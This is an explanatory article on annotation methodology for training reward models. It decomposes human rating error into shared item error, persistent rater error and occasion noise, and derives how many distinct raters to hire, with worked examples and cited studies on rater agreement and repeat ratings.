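# How many distinct raters to use when human raters share systematic errors

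## What averaging several ratings can and cannot correct

Much of what a language model learns about good and bad answers comes from people's judgments. A developer asks people to score the model's answers or to choose the better of two. People can't judge everything the model will write, so the developer uses their judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. If people gave scores, training moves that number towards the score. If they chose between answers, training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their two numbers. Training then widens the gap in favour of the answer that people chose. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that get high numbers from the reward model. If the reward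 model has learned an error in the ratings, this last step can train the language model to reproduce it.

Raters often disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which used a team of about 40 contractors, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. The figure was 72 per cent in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where raters chose the better of two summaries and chance agreement would have been 50 per cent. When the summarization team took the most common label of three raters, agreement with its own researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent. The usual reason to ask several people about one item (whatever the rater judges, such as one answer or one pair of answers) is that they make different mistakes, which can cancel out in an average or a majority vote. The team still usually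 collected one label per comparison so that it could cover as many comparisons as possible.

How much a developer gains from a fourth rater, or a fortieth, depends on what kind of error the raters make.

### Four parts of a rating

Suppose a rater scores a mathematical proof from 0 to 10. The proof has a gap that invalidates it. Its target value, the score it deserves by the standard the developer wants the model to learn, is 3. But the proof reads well, and nearly everyone in the pool (the raters whom the developer has recruited, trained and instructed in the same way) misses the gap and thinks the proof is worth about 6. The three extra points are shared item error, the error that a pool's raters have in common on an item.

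This rater also dislikes answers laid out as lists. The proof is a numbered list, so she takes off two points. This is persistent rater error, because she would do the same each time she rated this item and the other raters do not share the error. Lastly, she is tired and clicks on 5 when she means 4. The extra point is occasion noise, which changes when the same rater judges the same item again.

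So the recorded score is 3 + 3 − 2 + 1 = 5. If the developer asks her again the next morning, she gives a 4. If the developer asks a hundred of her colleagues, their average comes out near 6, which is further from the target than her single rating because her private errors happened to cancel part of the shared one. This cannot be the rule over many items, as the algebra below shows, but it illustrates that an average of many ratings approaches the common opinion of the pool rather than the truth.

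Shared errors have several sources. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the ways human judges introduce systematic error into a training signal. It gives the example of judges who cannot tell whether code will run by reading it. A pool of such judges will tend to reward code that looks right. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that annotators may agree while they all misread the concept or all follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. High agreement therefore does not rule out large errors.

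New ratings from the same pool of raters do not reveal the errors those raters share. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to judge a model with the same group of labellers who trained it, because good ratings show that the model has fitted those labellers' judgments, but not whether the judgments capture what the developer cares about. A different pool may have different shared errors, but it could also have the same ones.

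### Severity and comparisons

Some raters are strict about everything. This severity counts as persistent rater error because the strict rater repeats it and the others do not share it, but it cancels when one rater compares two answers.

A strict rater might give answer A a 5 and answer B a 7, while a lenient rater would give them 7 and 9. Both prefer B by two points, and both would choose it in a pairwise comparison. But if the lenient rater scores only A and the strict rater scores only B, both answers get a 7, and the scores no longer show the preference the raters share.

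Leniency shared by the whole pool also cancels in a comparison because it applies to both answers, but an error that affects only one of them does not cancel. A rater who dislikes lists will be biased against the list in any comparison with a paragraph, and a pool that is swayed by fluent proofs will prefer a fluent wrong proof to a clumsy correct one.

### The mean squared error of an average

Write v for the target value of an item and yᵣₜ for the score that rater r gives it on occasion t. Then

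yᵣₜ = v + s + pᵣ + oᵣₜ

where s is the shared item error, pᵣ the persistent error of rater r on this item, and oᵣₜ the occasion noise. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build a statistical framework for labelling on a similar split.

The terms need exact definitions if the algebra is to work. Let s be the error that would remain if every rater in the pool judged the item over and over and the developer averaged it all. Let pᵣ be the steady departure of rater r from that pool average, and let oᵣₜ be whatever is left. It follows that pᵣ averages zero over the pool and oᵣₜ averages zero over occasions. Assume further that the developer picks raters at random from a large pool and that they work separately, so that one rater's departures carry no information about another's. (Raters who see each other's scores break this assumption. One person's mistake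 can then spread to the rest, and an error that would have cancelled becomes a shared one.)

Now let R raters each score the item T times. The error of their average is

s + (average of the R persistent errors) + (average of the RT occasion errors).

The mean squared error is the square of this sum, averaged over items, raters and occasions. The cross terms vanish, leaving three squared terms, because each of the two averages has mean zero whatever the value of s and the occasion noise is independent of the persistent errors.

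The mean of s² is S. The sum of R independent persistent errors, each with variance P, has variance RP; dividing the sum by R divides its variance by R², which leaves P/R. By the same step the RT occasion errors, each with variance O, leave O/(RT). Hence

mean squared error = S + P/R + O/(RT).

S is the variance of the shared error if that error averages zero over the items. If the pool also scores every item too high, for example by half a point, S is that variance plus the square of the half point, 0.25.

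The first term does not depend on R or T, so averaging does not remove shared item error, however many raters from the pool take part and however often each one answers. S, the error that would remain with an unlimited number of raters, is the error floor.

Suppose that S = 0.5, P = 1.0 and O = 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 10. These round numbers are illustrative and come from no study. The last column gives the root mean squared error, a typical error in points on the scale.

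| Ratings of each item | S | P/R | O/(RT) | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, asked once | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| One rater, asked ten times | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 1.24 |
| Ten raters, each asked once | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Endless raters | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Ten answers from one person may cost the same as one answer from each of ten people, but they reduce error much less. Adding nine more answers from the first rater lowers the mean squared error by 0.45, while adding one answer from each of nine new raters lowers it by 1.35. Even unlimited answers from one rater would only bring the error down to 1.5, whereas two raters who answer once each bring it down to 1.25. Studies should therefore be planned around the number of distinct raters rather than the number of ratings.

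The single figure for S does not show how the shared error is distributed across items. A pool that overrates one item in eighteen by three points, and makes no shared error on the rest, has S = 9/18 = 0.5, as in the example. Adding raters would bring the average arbitrarily close to the target value on the other seventeen items, but on the overrated item the average would converge on a score three points too high.

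### Where the term "persistent" comes from

The same problem arises in learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn from examples. In one standard setting, an algorithm tries to learn an unknown rule by asking a "teacher" to label cases. If the teacher's errors are random and independent each time, the algorithm can ask the same question many times and take the majority answer. Goldman, Kearns and Schapire (1992), in *Exact Identification of Read-once Formulas Using Fixed Points of Amplification Functions*, wanted to rule out this method, which they thought uninteresting. In their model, chance decides on the first query whether the label for a case is wrong, and every later query about that case returns the same label. They suggested this could naturally be interpreted as a teacher who is wrong about certain cases and will not change his mind when asked again.

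*Learning with Queries Corrupted by Classification Noise* (Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman, 2001) compares independent and persistent noise. With independent noise, a large enough sample averages out the errors to any desired level of confidence. With persistent noise, there is a small chance that the teacher is wrong about every case, and then no algorithm can recover, because asking more questions only produces the same wrong answers.

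Because this model has only one teacher, "persistent" covers two kinds of error that matter separately to anyone who hires raters. Asking someone else can correct an error that one person keeps repeating, but not an error that the pool of raters shares. Research on crowdsourcing encounters shared errors, since a repeated question usually goes to a different worker. Mazumdar and Saha (2017), in *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, treat the crowd's combined answer, after any repetition, as fixed and possibly wrong. In their experiments with answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, majority voting sometimes increased the errors. Addanki, Galhotra and Saha (2021), in *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle*, likewise report from earlier work that repeated querying often leaves the error unchanged and sometimes increases it. This can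 happen when most of the pool is wrong about an item, because a single rater still has a fair chance of being right, while a large majority vote has almost none.

An independent error, such as occasion noise, is new with each rating. A persistent rater error recurs in every rating by the same rater but is independent between raters. A shared error recurs across all raters in the pool.

### Error and difference of taste

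So far we have assumed that every item has a target value. AISI states the same assumption in its agenda, where it supposes that a model's output has a quality that someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it immediately. This is reasonable for a proof but doubtful for much of what raters judge. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) show two comparisons from the same collection of summaries, one in which the raters were unanimous and one in which each summary got 11 votes. The even split need not mean that eleven raters made a mistake.

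Harvey and colleagues distinguish error, where an annotator does not follow the instructions, from subjectivity, where the label depends on the annotator's own values, feelings or beliefs. The rater who dislikes lists could fall into either category, depending on the developer's purpose. If the score is meant to track whether a proof is correct, her two points are an error. If the developer wants to learn how readers like answers to be laid out, they accurately report her taste, and a colleague who loves lists would be reporting his just as accurately. Asking her to rate again would not show which it is, because a consistent mistake and a consistent taste produce the same ratings, so the developer has to specify what the score should measure.

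One can often still use the formula by taking the average opinion of some population, such as the model's future users, as the target. P then measures how much people's tastes vary, alongside any steady mistakes, and P/R becomes something like the sampling error of an opinion poll. S measures how far the pool's average opinion lies from that of the users. This target is reasonable, but an average doesn't show how opinion divides. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models separated the two answers in contested pairs about as decisively as in pairs on which raters agreed, even when trained on every individual label rather than just the majority vote. Paying for more raters per item will not by itself make such a model reflect the disagreement. If the developer wants the model to learn how opinion divides, the mean squared error of an average is the wrong thing to minimize.

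## Measuring each kind of error in a pilot study

So far S, P and O have had invented values. A developer can estimate the real ones with a pilot study before the main labelling job begins. The pilot needs reference items, which are items whose target value the developer knows from a source better than the raters, such as a test result or a careful expert check. It goes in this order:

1. Draw a sample of the prompts and answers that the main job will cover, and find out the target value of each.
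2. Have every pilot rater score every one of these items, working alone.
3. About two weeks later, give each rater some of the same items again, in a new order and without mentioning that they are repeats.
4. Subtract the target value from every rating, and use the products of these errors to separate S, P and O.

Every rater has to see every item because the calculation compares different people's errors on the same item. Chew and colleagues also recommend that annotators label the same items and repeat some judgments over time, because sparse data can make the sources of error hard to tell apart.

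The pilot should also resemble the main job. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators chose when to label tweets. Their agreement, measured by κ (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within the same minute and 0.65 for tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. The study did not assign tweets to these groups at random, so the delay may not have caused the difference. Still, a pilot that a few people finish in one sitting could show higher agreement than a job that runs for months.

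The two-week wait keeps raters from answering from memory. If they remember their first answers, the pilot will underestimate O and overestimate P. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), a review of computational linguistics, found only 56 publications out of more than 80,000 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Most of those that gave enough detail had repeated the items in the same session. In two studies it covered that varied the interval, consistency fell as the interval grew. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) found no further decline between two weeks and eight, though it had few data points.

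Some raters will drop out before the pilot ends. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 of the 30 people who began the first task completed both rounds of all four tasks, so a developer who needs ten raters at the end should recruit more than ten.

When the items are pairs of answers, the researcher can also swap the two answers on the second showing, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did. This makes the pair harder to recognise. But a rater's habit of favouring the first answer will then show up as occasion noise, although it would lead to the same choice both times if the order stayed the same.

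### From errors to variances

In the error model, a rater's error on an item is s + p + o: the shared item error, her persistent error and the occasion noise. Take two raters who score the same item and multiply their errors:

(s + p₁ + o₁)(s + p₂ + o₂).

Over many items and pairs of raters, every term except s² averages to zero because the two raters' private errors are independent, so the mean product estimates S.

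If both errors come from one rater on two occasions, p is the same in both brackets. The s² and p² terms then remain after averaging, so the mean product estimates S + P. Squaring a single error also keeps o², so the mean square estimates S + P + O. The mean square minus the mean product estimates O, and the mean product minus S estimates P, with S estimated from pairs of different raters.

In the following table two raters score four answers twice. The numbers are invented so that the results come out exactly.

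| Answer | Target value | A's ratings | B's ratings | A's errors | B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6, 5 | 5, 6 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 6, 5 | 5, 6 | −1, −2 | −2, −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6, 7 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | −2, −1 |
| 4 | 8 | 8, 7 | 9, 8 | 0, −1 | 1, 0 |

For each answer, multiplying each of A's errors by each of B's gives four products. For answer 1 they are 2×1, 2×2, 1×1 and 1×2, which add up to 9. The totals for the other three answers are 9, −9 and −1. All 16 products add up to 8, so their average, S, is 0.5.

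Multiplying each rater's two errors on an answer gives eight products, which add up to 12, so their average is S + P = 1.5. The 16 squared errors add up to 32, so their average is S + P + O = 2.0. With S = 0.5, this gives P = 1.0 and O = 0.5, the values in the running example.

The errors in the table average zero. If the errors in a pilot don't, the estimate of S includes the square of the constant bias, unless the developer first subtracts the mean error from every error. The developer can remove the bias this way if they only want to know which answer is better, but should leave it in if they will train on the scores themselves.

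The developer can estimate P and O without target values, because subtracting one rating of an item from another cancels both the target value and the shared error. Half the mean squared difference between one rater's two ratings of an item estimates O. In the table, these two ratings always differ by one point, so O = 1/2. Half the mean squared difference between two raters' ratings of the same item estimates P + O, which is 3.0/2 = 1.5 here. Only S requires reference items, so the developer can measure P and O on ordinary items, which cost less.

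### Why agreement does not show shared error

Answers 1 and 2 in the table received the same ratings, but the two raters overrated answer 1 and underrated answer 2. Without the target values, a developer would see only that the raters agree closely and that both answers appear middling.

Using the raters' own average as the target doesn't help, because their errors around it must sum to zero. Whenever A is above the average, B is below it, so the mean product of their errors in the table would be −0.625. With more raters, the mean product would approach zero, however large S really is.

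The usual measures of agreement count shared error as signal. Reliability, in the sense that matters here, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between items. But when everyone overrates an answer, it stands out from the others just as a better answer would. Let V be the variance of the target values, and suppose that the shared errors have mean zero and are unrelated to the targets. Then

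reliability of one rating = (V + S)/(V + S + P + O).

With V = 4 and the values from the running example, the reliability is 4.5/6 = 0.75. If S rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the reliability increases to 5.5/7 = 0.79, even though the mean squared error of a single rating rises from 2.0 to 3.0.

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of this kind to 1,053 sets of ratings of 200 conversations about films. The model separates differences between conversations from differences in the raters' severity, and treats the rest as residual noise. The reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for the accuracy of its recommendations. For an average of about five ratings, the reliability for accuracy was 0.69. But the raters' scores on many of the 18 questions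 were correlated, and the researchers concluded that one overall impression of a conversation had influenced most of the answers. If raters tend to rate the recommendations in a pleasant conversation as accurate, some of the reliability for accuracy comes from agreement about pleasantness. Measuring how much would require target values for accuracy.

In measurement theory, validity is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, from Unofficial Google Data Science, describes a case where the difference between reliability and validity mattered in practice. Generalist raters checked advertisements for policy violations, some with the existing software tools and some with new ones, and the analysts compared both groups with experts. The raters with the existing tools agreed with one another more than the experts did, but they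 flagged too many advertisements. The raters with the new tools agreed less among themselves, but their combined judgments were much closer to the experts'. If the company had chosen its tools by agreement alone, it would have kept the worse ones.

Even so, people commonly assume that labels are reliable when annotators agree on them, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) calls this assumption fundamental to annotation methodology. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) presents a tool that relies on it to grade individuals, scoring each annotator on a weighted combination of agreement with herself and agreement with the others. If most of a pool misses the gap in a proof, such a score will favour the people who miss it over the one who finds it.

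### Where target values come from

Planted errors give the developer the most control. If someone removes a step from a sound proof, they know exactly what is wrong with the result. But planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes, and people can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of.

Executable tests work well for code because they take little effort to run and their results don't depend on how a program looks. They check only the behaviour their author thought of, so a faulty program can pass. They are also little help in judging an essay.

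Outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true, are often close to what the developer cares about, but they arrive late and depend partly on luck. A forecaster who gave an event an 80 per cent chance may have been right to do so even if it didn't happen.

Experts can judge almost anything, so they are the likely choice for open-ended answers. They should have hours rather than the minutes raters get, be able to run code and look up sources, and not see the pool's ratings before giving their own. But Unofficial Google Data Science warns that experts also make mistakes, that items may be ambiguous, and that a concept's meaning can change over time. Fluent prose may also sway experts, as it does everyone else.

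An error in the target value looks like an error that all the raters share, because it shifts every rating's apparent error by the same amount. Suppose two of 50 reference items have targets that are wrong by three points, and these errors are unrelated to the raters' own. On average this adds 2 × 9/50 = 0.36 to the estimate of S, so a pool with S = 0.5 appears to have S = 0.86. If instead the expert makes the same mistake as the pool, the ratings match the target and the shared error disappears from the estimate.

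It makes sense to recheck items where all the raters depart from the target in the same direction, along with a random sample of the other items. Rechecking only the first group would miss the cases where the expert and the raters were wrong together, and the corrections would tend to lower S.

If two experts work separately, the developer can improve the calculation by measuring rater A's error from one expert's target and rater B's error from the other's, then multiplying the two errors. Mistakes that only one expert makes tend to average out of this product if they are unrelated to the pool's errors and have no constant bias, but mistakes that both experts make remain.

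### How many reference items to use

The number of reference items, K, limits how precisely a pilot can estimate S, even if it has so many raters that their average shows the shared error on each item exactly. In that case, the estimate is the mean of K squared errors. If the shared errors are normally distributed with mean zero, its relative standard error is √(2/K), which is 20 per cent for 50 items and 10 per cent for 200. An estimate of 0.5 from 50 items would have a standard error of about 0.1, so the real value could be 0.3 or 0.7.

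With a limited number of raters, their private errors add uncertainty. If those errors are also normal and independent between items, the variance of the estimate is

[2S² + 4S(P + O)/R + 2(P + O)²/(R(R − 1))]/K

when each of R raters scores every item once. For the running example and 50 items, the relative standard error is 58 per cent with two raters, 33 per cent with five and 26 per cent with ten. Two raters are clearly too few. Müller and colleagues planned their study around 200 conversations and five raters for each. A pilot of that size would estimate S in the example with a relative standard error of about 16 per cent.

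General severity makes matters somewhat worse, because adding items does not average it out. Only more raters will.

Assuming a normal distribution is also optimistic. For the pool that overrates one item in eighteen, about 6 per cent of pilots with 50 reference items will include no such item and will give an estimate of S near zero instead of 0.5. With 20 reference items, about a third of pilots will have this problem.

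A developer can get a more realistic standard error from the bootstrap. This involves drawing K items at random from the pilot, with repetition allowed, recalculating S, and repeating the process about a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which items were in the pilot. However, the bootstrap cannot account for a rare error that the pilot missed. If the developer suspects that raters misjudge a particular kind of item, such as fluent but invalid proofs, it is better to include extra items of that kind and weight them by how often they occur in the main job.

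### A study with the consensus as its target

Chew and colleagues tried to separate sources of error in 500 natural language inference items. The task is to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled each item and explained their labels. Two months later, the same annotators read everyone's labels and explanations, without knowing whose they were, and judged whether each one made sense.

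For the main analysis, the researchers treated the label that received the most favourable judgments in this second round as true and any other label as an error. They found that the chance of an error had a standard deviation of 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between what they call trials.

These figures are in log-odds, not rating-scale points. The chance of an error was about 18 per cent for a typical item and annotator, about 32 per cent for an item one standard deviation harder than average, and about 23 per cent for an annotator one standard deviation more prone to error. The item figure measures how unevenly errors are spread across items, and the annotator figure measures how much these four annotators differ in their overall error rates. Neither figure can be squared and used as S or P.

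No annotator labelled an item twice, so the figure of 0.22 does not measure occasion noise. The two "trials" are two ways of coding the same label. One counts the label as an error if it differs from the consensus. The other also considers whether the annotator later thought her own explanation made sense.

The study cannot detect errors in the consensus. If all four annotators misread an item in the same way and accept one another's explanations, the analysis counts all four labels as correct. The large variation between items shows that annotators depart from the consensus more on some items than on others, but not how often the consensus was wrong.

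The researchers then changed the definition of an error, counting a label as wrong only if the annotator who gave it later rejected her own explanation. The standard deviation between annotators rose to 1.19 and the one between items fell to 0.05. Ambiguous items, those for which annotators had accepted more than one label, had about nine times the odds of an error when judged against the consensus, but lower odds than the other items when annotators judged themselves. The researchers concluded that, for this task, it was better to think of each annotator as having her own truth. They may be right, but this definition also counts an annotator as correct when she makes a mistake and stands by it. Since the same labels can give such different results, the developer should decide what the target is before looking at the ratings.

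### What people do when they label an item again

Measuring occasion noise requires the same raters to judge the same items afresh. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 crowd workers labelled 50 items for each of four language tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. Workers gave the same label both times in 74.2 per cent of cases, while two different workers agreed in 66.7 per cent. The hate-speech study by Abercrombie and colleagues, with 22 annotators and 96 items, found similar rates, with annotators agreeing with themselves 74.5 per cent of the time and with each other 64.2 per cent of the time.

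When a label is simply yes or no, the squared difference between two labels is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't, so the variance is half the percentage that differ. In the hate-speech study, people changed their own label 25.5 per cent of the time, so O was about 0.13. Two people differed 35.8 per cent of the time, so P + O was about 0.18 and P only about 0.05. More than two thirds of the apparent disagreement between people was inconsistency within them. In the running example, by contrast, P is twice O. If a pilot gives a result similar to the hate-speech study's, a second answer from the same rater is worth nearly as much as an answer from someone new.

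The ratio may not be the same in other studies. Earlier annotators had disagreed strongly on the 50 items per task in *Consistency is Key*, and some of the crowd workers may not have been paying attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters compared pairs of model responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair a second time, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the question.

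The hate-speech study also shows that a group of raters can be consistent and still share errors. The annotators' majority vote was the same in both rounds for 88.4 per cent of the items, so the pool as a whole was fairly consistent. But it matched the dataset's original labels on only 71.7 per cent, although the two people who made those labels had reportedly agreed almost perfectly. If each item has one correct label, then on more than a quarter of the items at least one of the two groups was wrong, and neither group's own ratings indicate which.

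Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment did not support their idea that self-agreement could explain why annotators disagree with each other. They had proposed that an item is probably subjective if annotators are consistent with themselves but not with each other, and ambiguous or difficult if they are neither. Two researchers who tried to sort the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones often disagreed, and their final categories had no significant relation to either kind of agreement. The proposal also classes items as straightforward and of good quality when annotators agree both with themselves and with each other, so a proof with a gap that every annotator misses every time would be classed that way too.

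Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use relabelling to correct for occasion noise. They define a person's primary label as the one she would give most often if she judged the same item many times without remembering. Let f be the chance that she gives the other label on any one occasion. She contradicts herself when exactly one of two answers departs from her primary label, so the rate of self-disagreement is 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

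f = (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2,

where d is the observed rate of self-disagreement. A rate of 25.5 per cent, as in the hate-speech study, implies f = 0.15 if every person and item has the same f. Since some items are harder than others, Gordon and colleagues calculate f separately for groups of items with similar levels of disagreement. On a well-known collection of comments labelled for toxicity, their average was 0.122.

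They then estimate the labels each person would give if they always gave their primary label, and score a classifier against each person's label rather than the majority's. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. Published models had reached 0.95 against majority labels. Under the new scoring, a perfect predictor of the majority reached only 0.73, because many people's settled opinions differ from the majority's. The correction removes O but leaves P and S as part of each person's opinion. That is reasonable if the question is how many people would find a comment toxic. In the proof example, though, it would give the classifier credit for agreeing with everyone who missed the gap.

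## Calculating the number of raters for numerical scores

If each rater scores an item once, the mean squared error of R raters' average is S + (P + O)/R. Hiring more people from the same pool changes only the second term, so the developer has to decide how far above the floor S the error may stay. Call this accepted excess x. Setting (P + O)/R equal to x gives

R = (P + O)/x,

rounded up to a whole number.

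In the running example P + O = 1.5, so limiting the excess to 0.15 takes 10 raters and limiting it to 0.05 takes 30. S does not appear in the formula, but it matters for the choice of x. With S at 0.5, going from 10 raters to 30 lowers the mean squared error from 0.65 to 0.55 and the typical error from 0.81 points to 0.74. If S were 5, few people would pay for the same 20 extra raters, because they would lower the typical error only from 2.27 points to 2.25.

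The gain from each additional rater shrinks quickly. Adding one rater to R raters lowers the mean squared error by (P + O)/(R(R + 1)). In the example, the fourth rater lowers it by 0.125 and the fortieth by about 0.001.

Since R is proportional to P + O, any error in the pilot's estimate of P + O produces the same percentage error in R. If P + O is really 1.9, ten raters leave an excess of 0.19. A cautious developer can use the upper end of the bootstrap interval for P + O in the formula instead of the best estimate.

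### The effective number of raters

Another way to express the limit on averaging is the effective number of raters. This is how many raters with independent errors would give an average as accurate as the actual raters' average.

Write σ² for the mean squared error of one rating, S + P + O, and let ρ = S/σ². If the errors average zero over the items, ρ is the correlation between two raters' errors on the same item. Then S = ρσ² and P + O = (1 − ρ)σ², so the mean squared error of R raters' average is

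ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/R = σ²[1 + (R − 1)ρ]/R.

The average of n raters with independent errors of the same size would have a mean squared error of σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = R/(1 + (R − 1)ρ).

As R grows, n approaches 1/ρ. In the running example, ρ = 0.5/2.0 = 0.25, so no number of raters from this pool provides more information than four independent raters.

| Raters, each asked once | Excess over the floor | Mean squared error | Effective number | Part of the error that is shared |
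|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 3.1 | 77% |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.515 | 3.9 | 97% |

The last column is S divided by the mean squared error. With ten raters, more than three quarters of the remaining error is shared error, which an eleventh rater cannot reduce. Getting halfway to the limit takes (1 − ρ)/ρ raters, which is three in this case, and getting three quarters of the way takes three times as many.

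Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for information sources in general, focusing on normally distributed errors. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and wrote that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

Robin Hogarth had already asked in 1978 how many experts one should consult when their opinions overlap. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate his answer, which is about validity, here the correlation between the experts' average and the truth. If J experts have a mean validity of v and their opinions have a mean correlation of c with one another, the validity of their average is

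v√J/√(1 + (J − 1)c).

With V = 4 for the variance of the target values, as in the previous section, a single rating in the running example has a validity of 0.82. Averaging five ratings raises this to 0.91 and averaging ten raises it to 0.93, while an unlimited number of raters would reach only 0.94. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few people. Hogarth also found that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation within the group can help more than adding one who is more accurate. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, go further and conclude that the best judge to add is the one who differs most from the others. More people from the same pool usually won't differ enough, but people from another pool might.

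Hogarth's c is the correlation between opinions, whereas ρ is the correlation between errors. They are easy to mix up because both formulas contain the same expression. In the running example, the raters' scores correlate at 0.75, mostly because everyone gives good answers high scores. Someone who used 0.75 for ρ would conclude that ten raters are worth 1.3 independent ones instead of 3.1.

The same caution applies to published correlations between experts' estimates, which can be high because the experts are all nearly right. Broomell and Budescu, whose model describes this kind of correlation, cite values of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff who forecast how many pages *Time* magazine would sell, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. They take such values to suggest that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. If 0.76 were an error correlation, any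 number of experts would be equivalent to at most 1.3 independent ones. But a correlation between estimates doesn't establish that limit, so the developer should calculate ρ from errors on reference items.

The usual correlation formula subtracts each rater's mean error, which removes any constant bias. A developer who wants to keep the bias in S should calculate ρ as S/(S + P + O) instead.

### Asking a rater again or adding a new one

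Everything above assumes one answer per person. Asking the same people again can make sense when finding and training new ones is expensive, but otherwise it seems like poor value because it reduces only occasion noise.

Suppose that each new rater costs c₁ per item and each rating costs c₂. The cost c₁ is what the developer pays once per rater, such as for recruitment and training, divided by the number of items that the rater will score. The cost c₂ includes reading time, because a rater has to reread the item to make a fresh judgment the second time.

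With R raters who each answer T times, an item costs R(c₁ + c₂T) and the excess over the floor is (P + O/T)/R. Multiplying the two cancels R:

(c₁ + c₂T)(P + O/T) = c₁P + c₂O + c₂PT + c₁O/T.

For a fixed budget, the excess is this product divided by the budget, so the developer should choose the T that makes the product smallest. The first two terms do not involve T. The last two have a constant product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

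T = √(c₁O/(c₂P)).

Suppose a job needs specialists who each cost $1,600 to recruit and train and score 100 items, so c₁ is $16, and each rating costs $2. With P = 1.0 and O = 0.5, the best T is √(16 × 0.5/(2 × 1.0)) = 2. Ten specialists who each rate an item twice leave an excess of 1.25/10 = 0.125 and cost $200 per item. Twelve who each rate it once leave the same excess and cost $216. Even with training this expensive, asking each specialist twice saves only about 7 per cent.

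T has to be a whole number, and a second rating from the same person is worth its cost only if c₁O is greater than 2c₂P. In the running example, this means that a new rater must cost more than four times as much per item as a rating. Crowd workers who need little training will rarely meet that condition, so the developer should ask each of them once. If people are very inconsistent, repeat ratings are worthwhile at a lower c₁. In the hate-speech study from the previous section, O was about 2.5 times P. With that ratio, a second rating would be worth its cost if c₁ exceeded 0.8c₂, and the specialists should answer four or five times each.

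### Experiments with repeated guesses

Unlimited repeat ratings from one person leave an error of S + P, and R new raters who each rate once leave S + (P + O)/R. The two are equal when R = 1 + O/P, so in the running example unlimited repeats from one person could replace 1.5 new raters.

In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) derive the same expression and estimate it from three contests run by Holland Casino, a Dutch state-owned chain. During the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, every visitor received a code to guess how many small objects were in a transparent container. The container held 12,564 objects in 2013, 23,363 in 2014 and 22,186 in 2015. Those who came closest shared €100,000. Players made about 1.2 million guesses in total, and around 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

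The researchers measured error on a logarithmic scale because a few enormous guesses would otherwise dominate the average. In 2015, the ordinary mean was about ten times the true number. In 2013, the mean squared error was 3.12 for players' first guesses, 2.73 for their second and 2.47 for the average of the two, so guessing again helped. But the average of five guesses from one person was only as accurate as the average of 1.4 to 1.7 guesses from different people, depending on the year and on which players the analysis included. Averaging ten guesses from one person was equivalent to averaging 1.6 to 2.0 from different people, and averaging an unlimited number was equivalent to 1.6 to 2.1.

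Some of that gain came from learning, since players' later guesses were better than their earlier ones. When the researchers removed this effect by putting each person's guesses in random order, an unlimited number of guesses from one person was worth between 1.46 and 1.57 people. The formula then gives a P about twice O, as in the running example.

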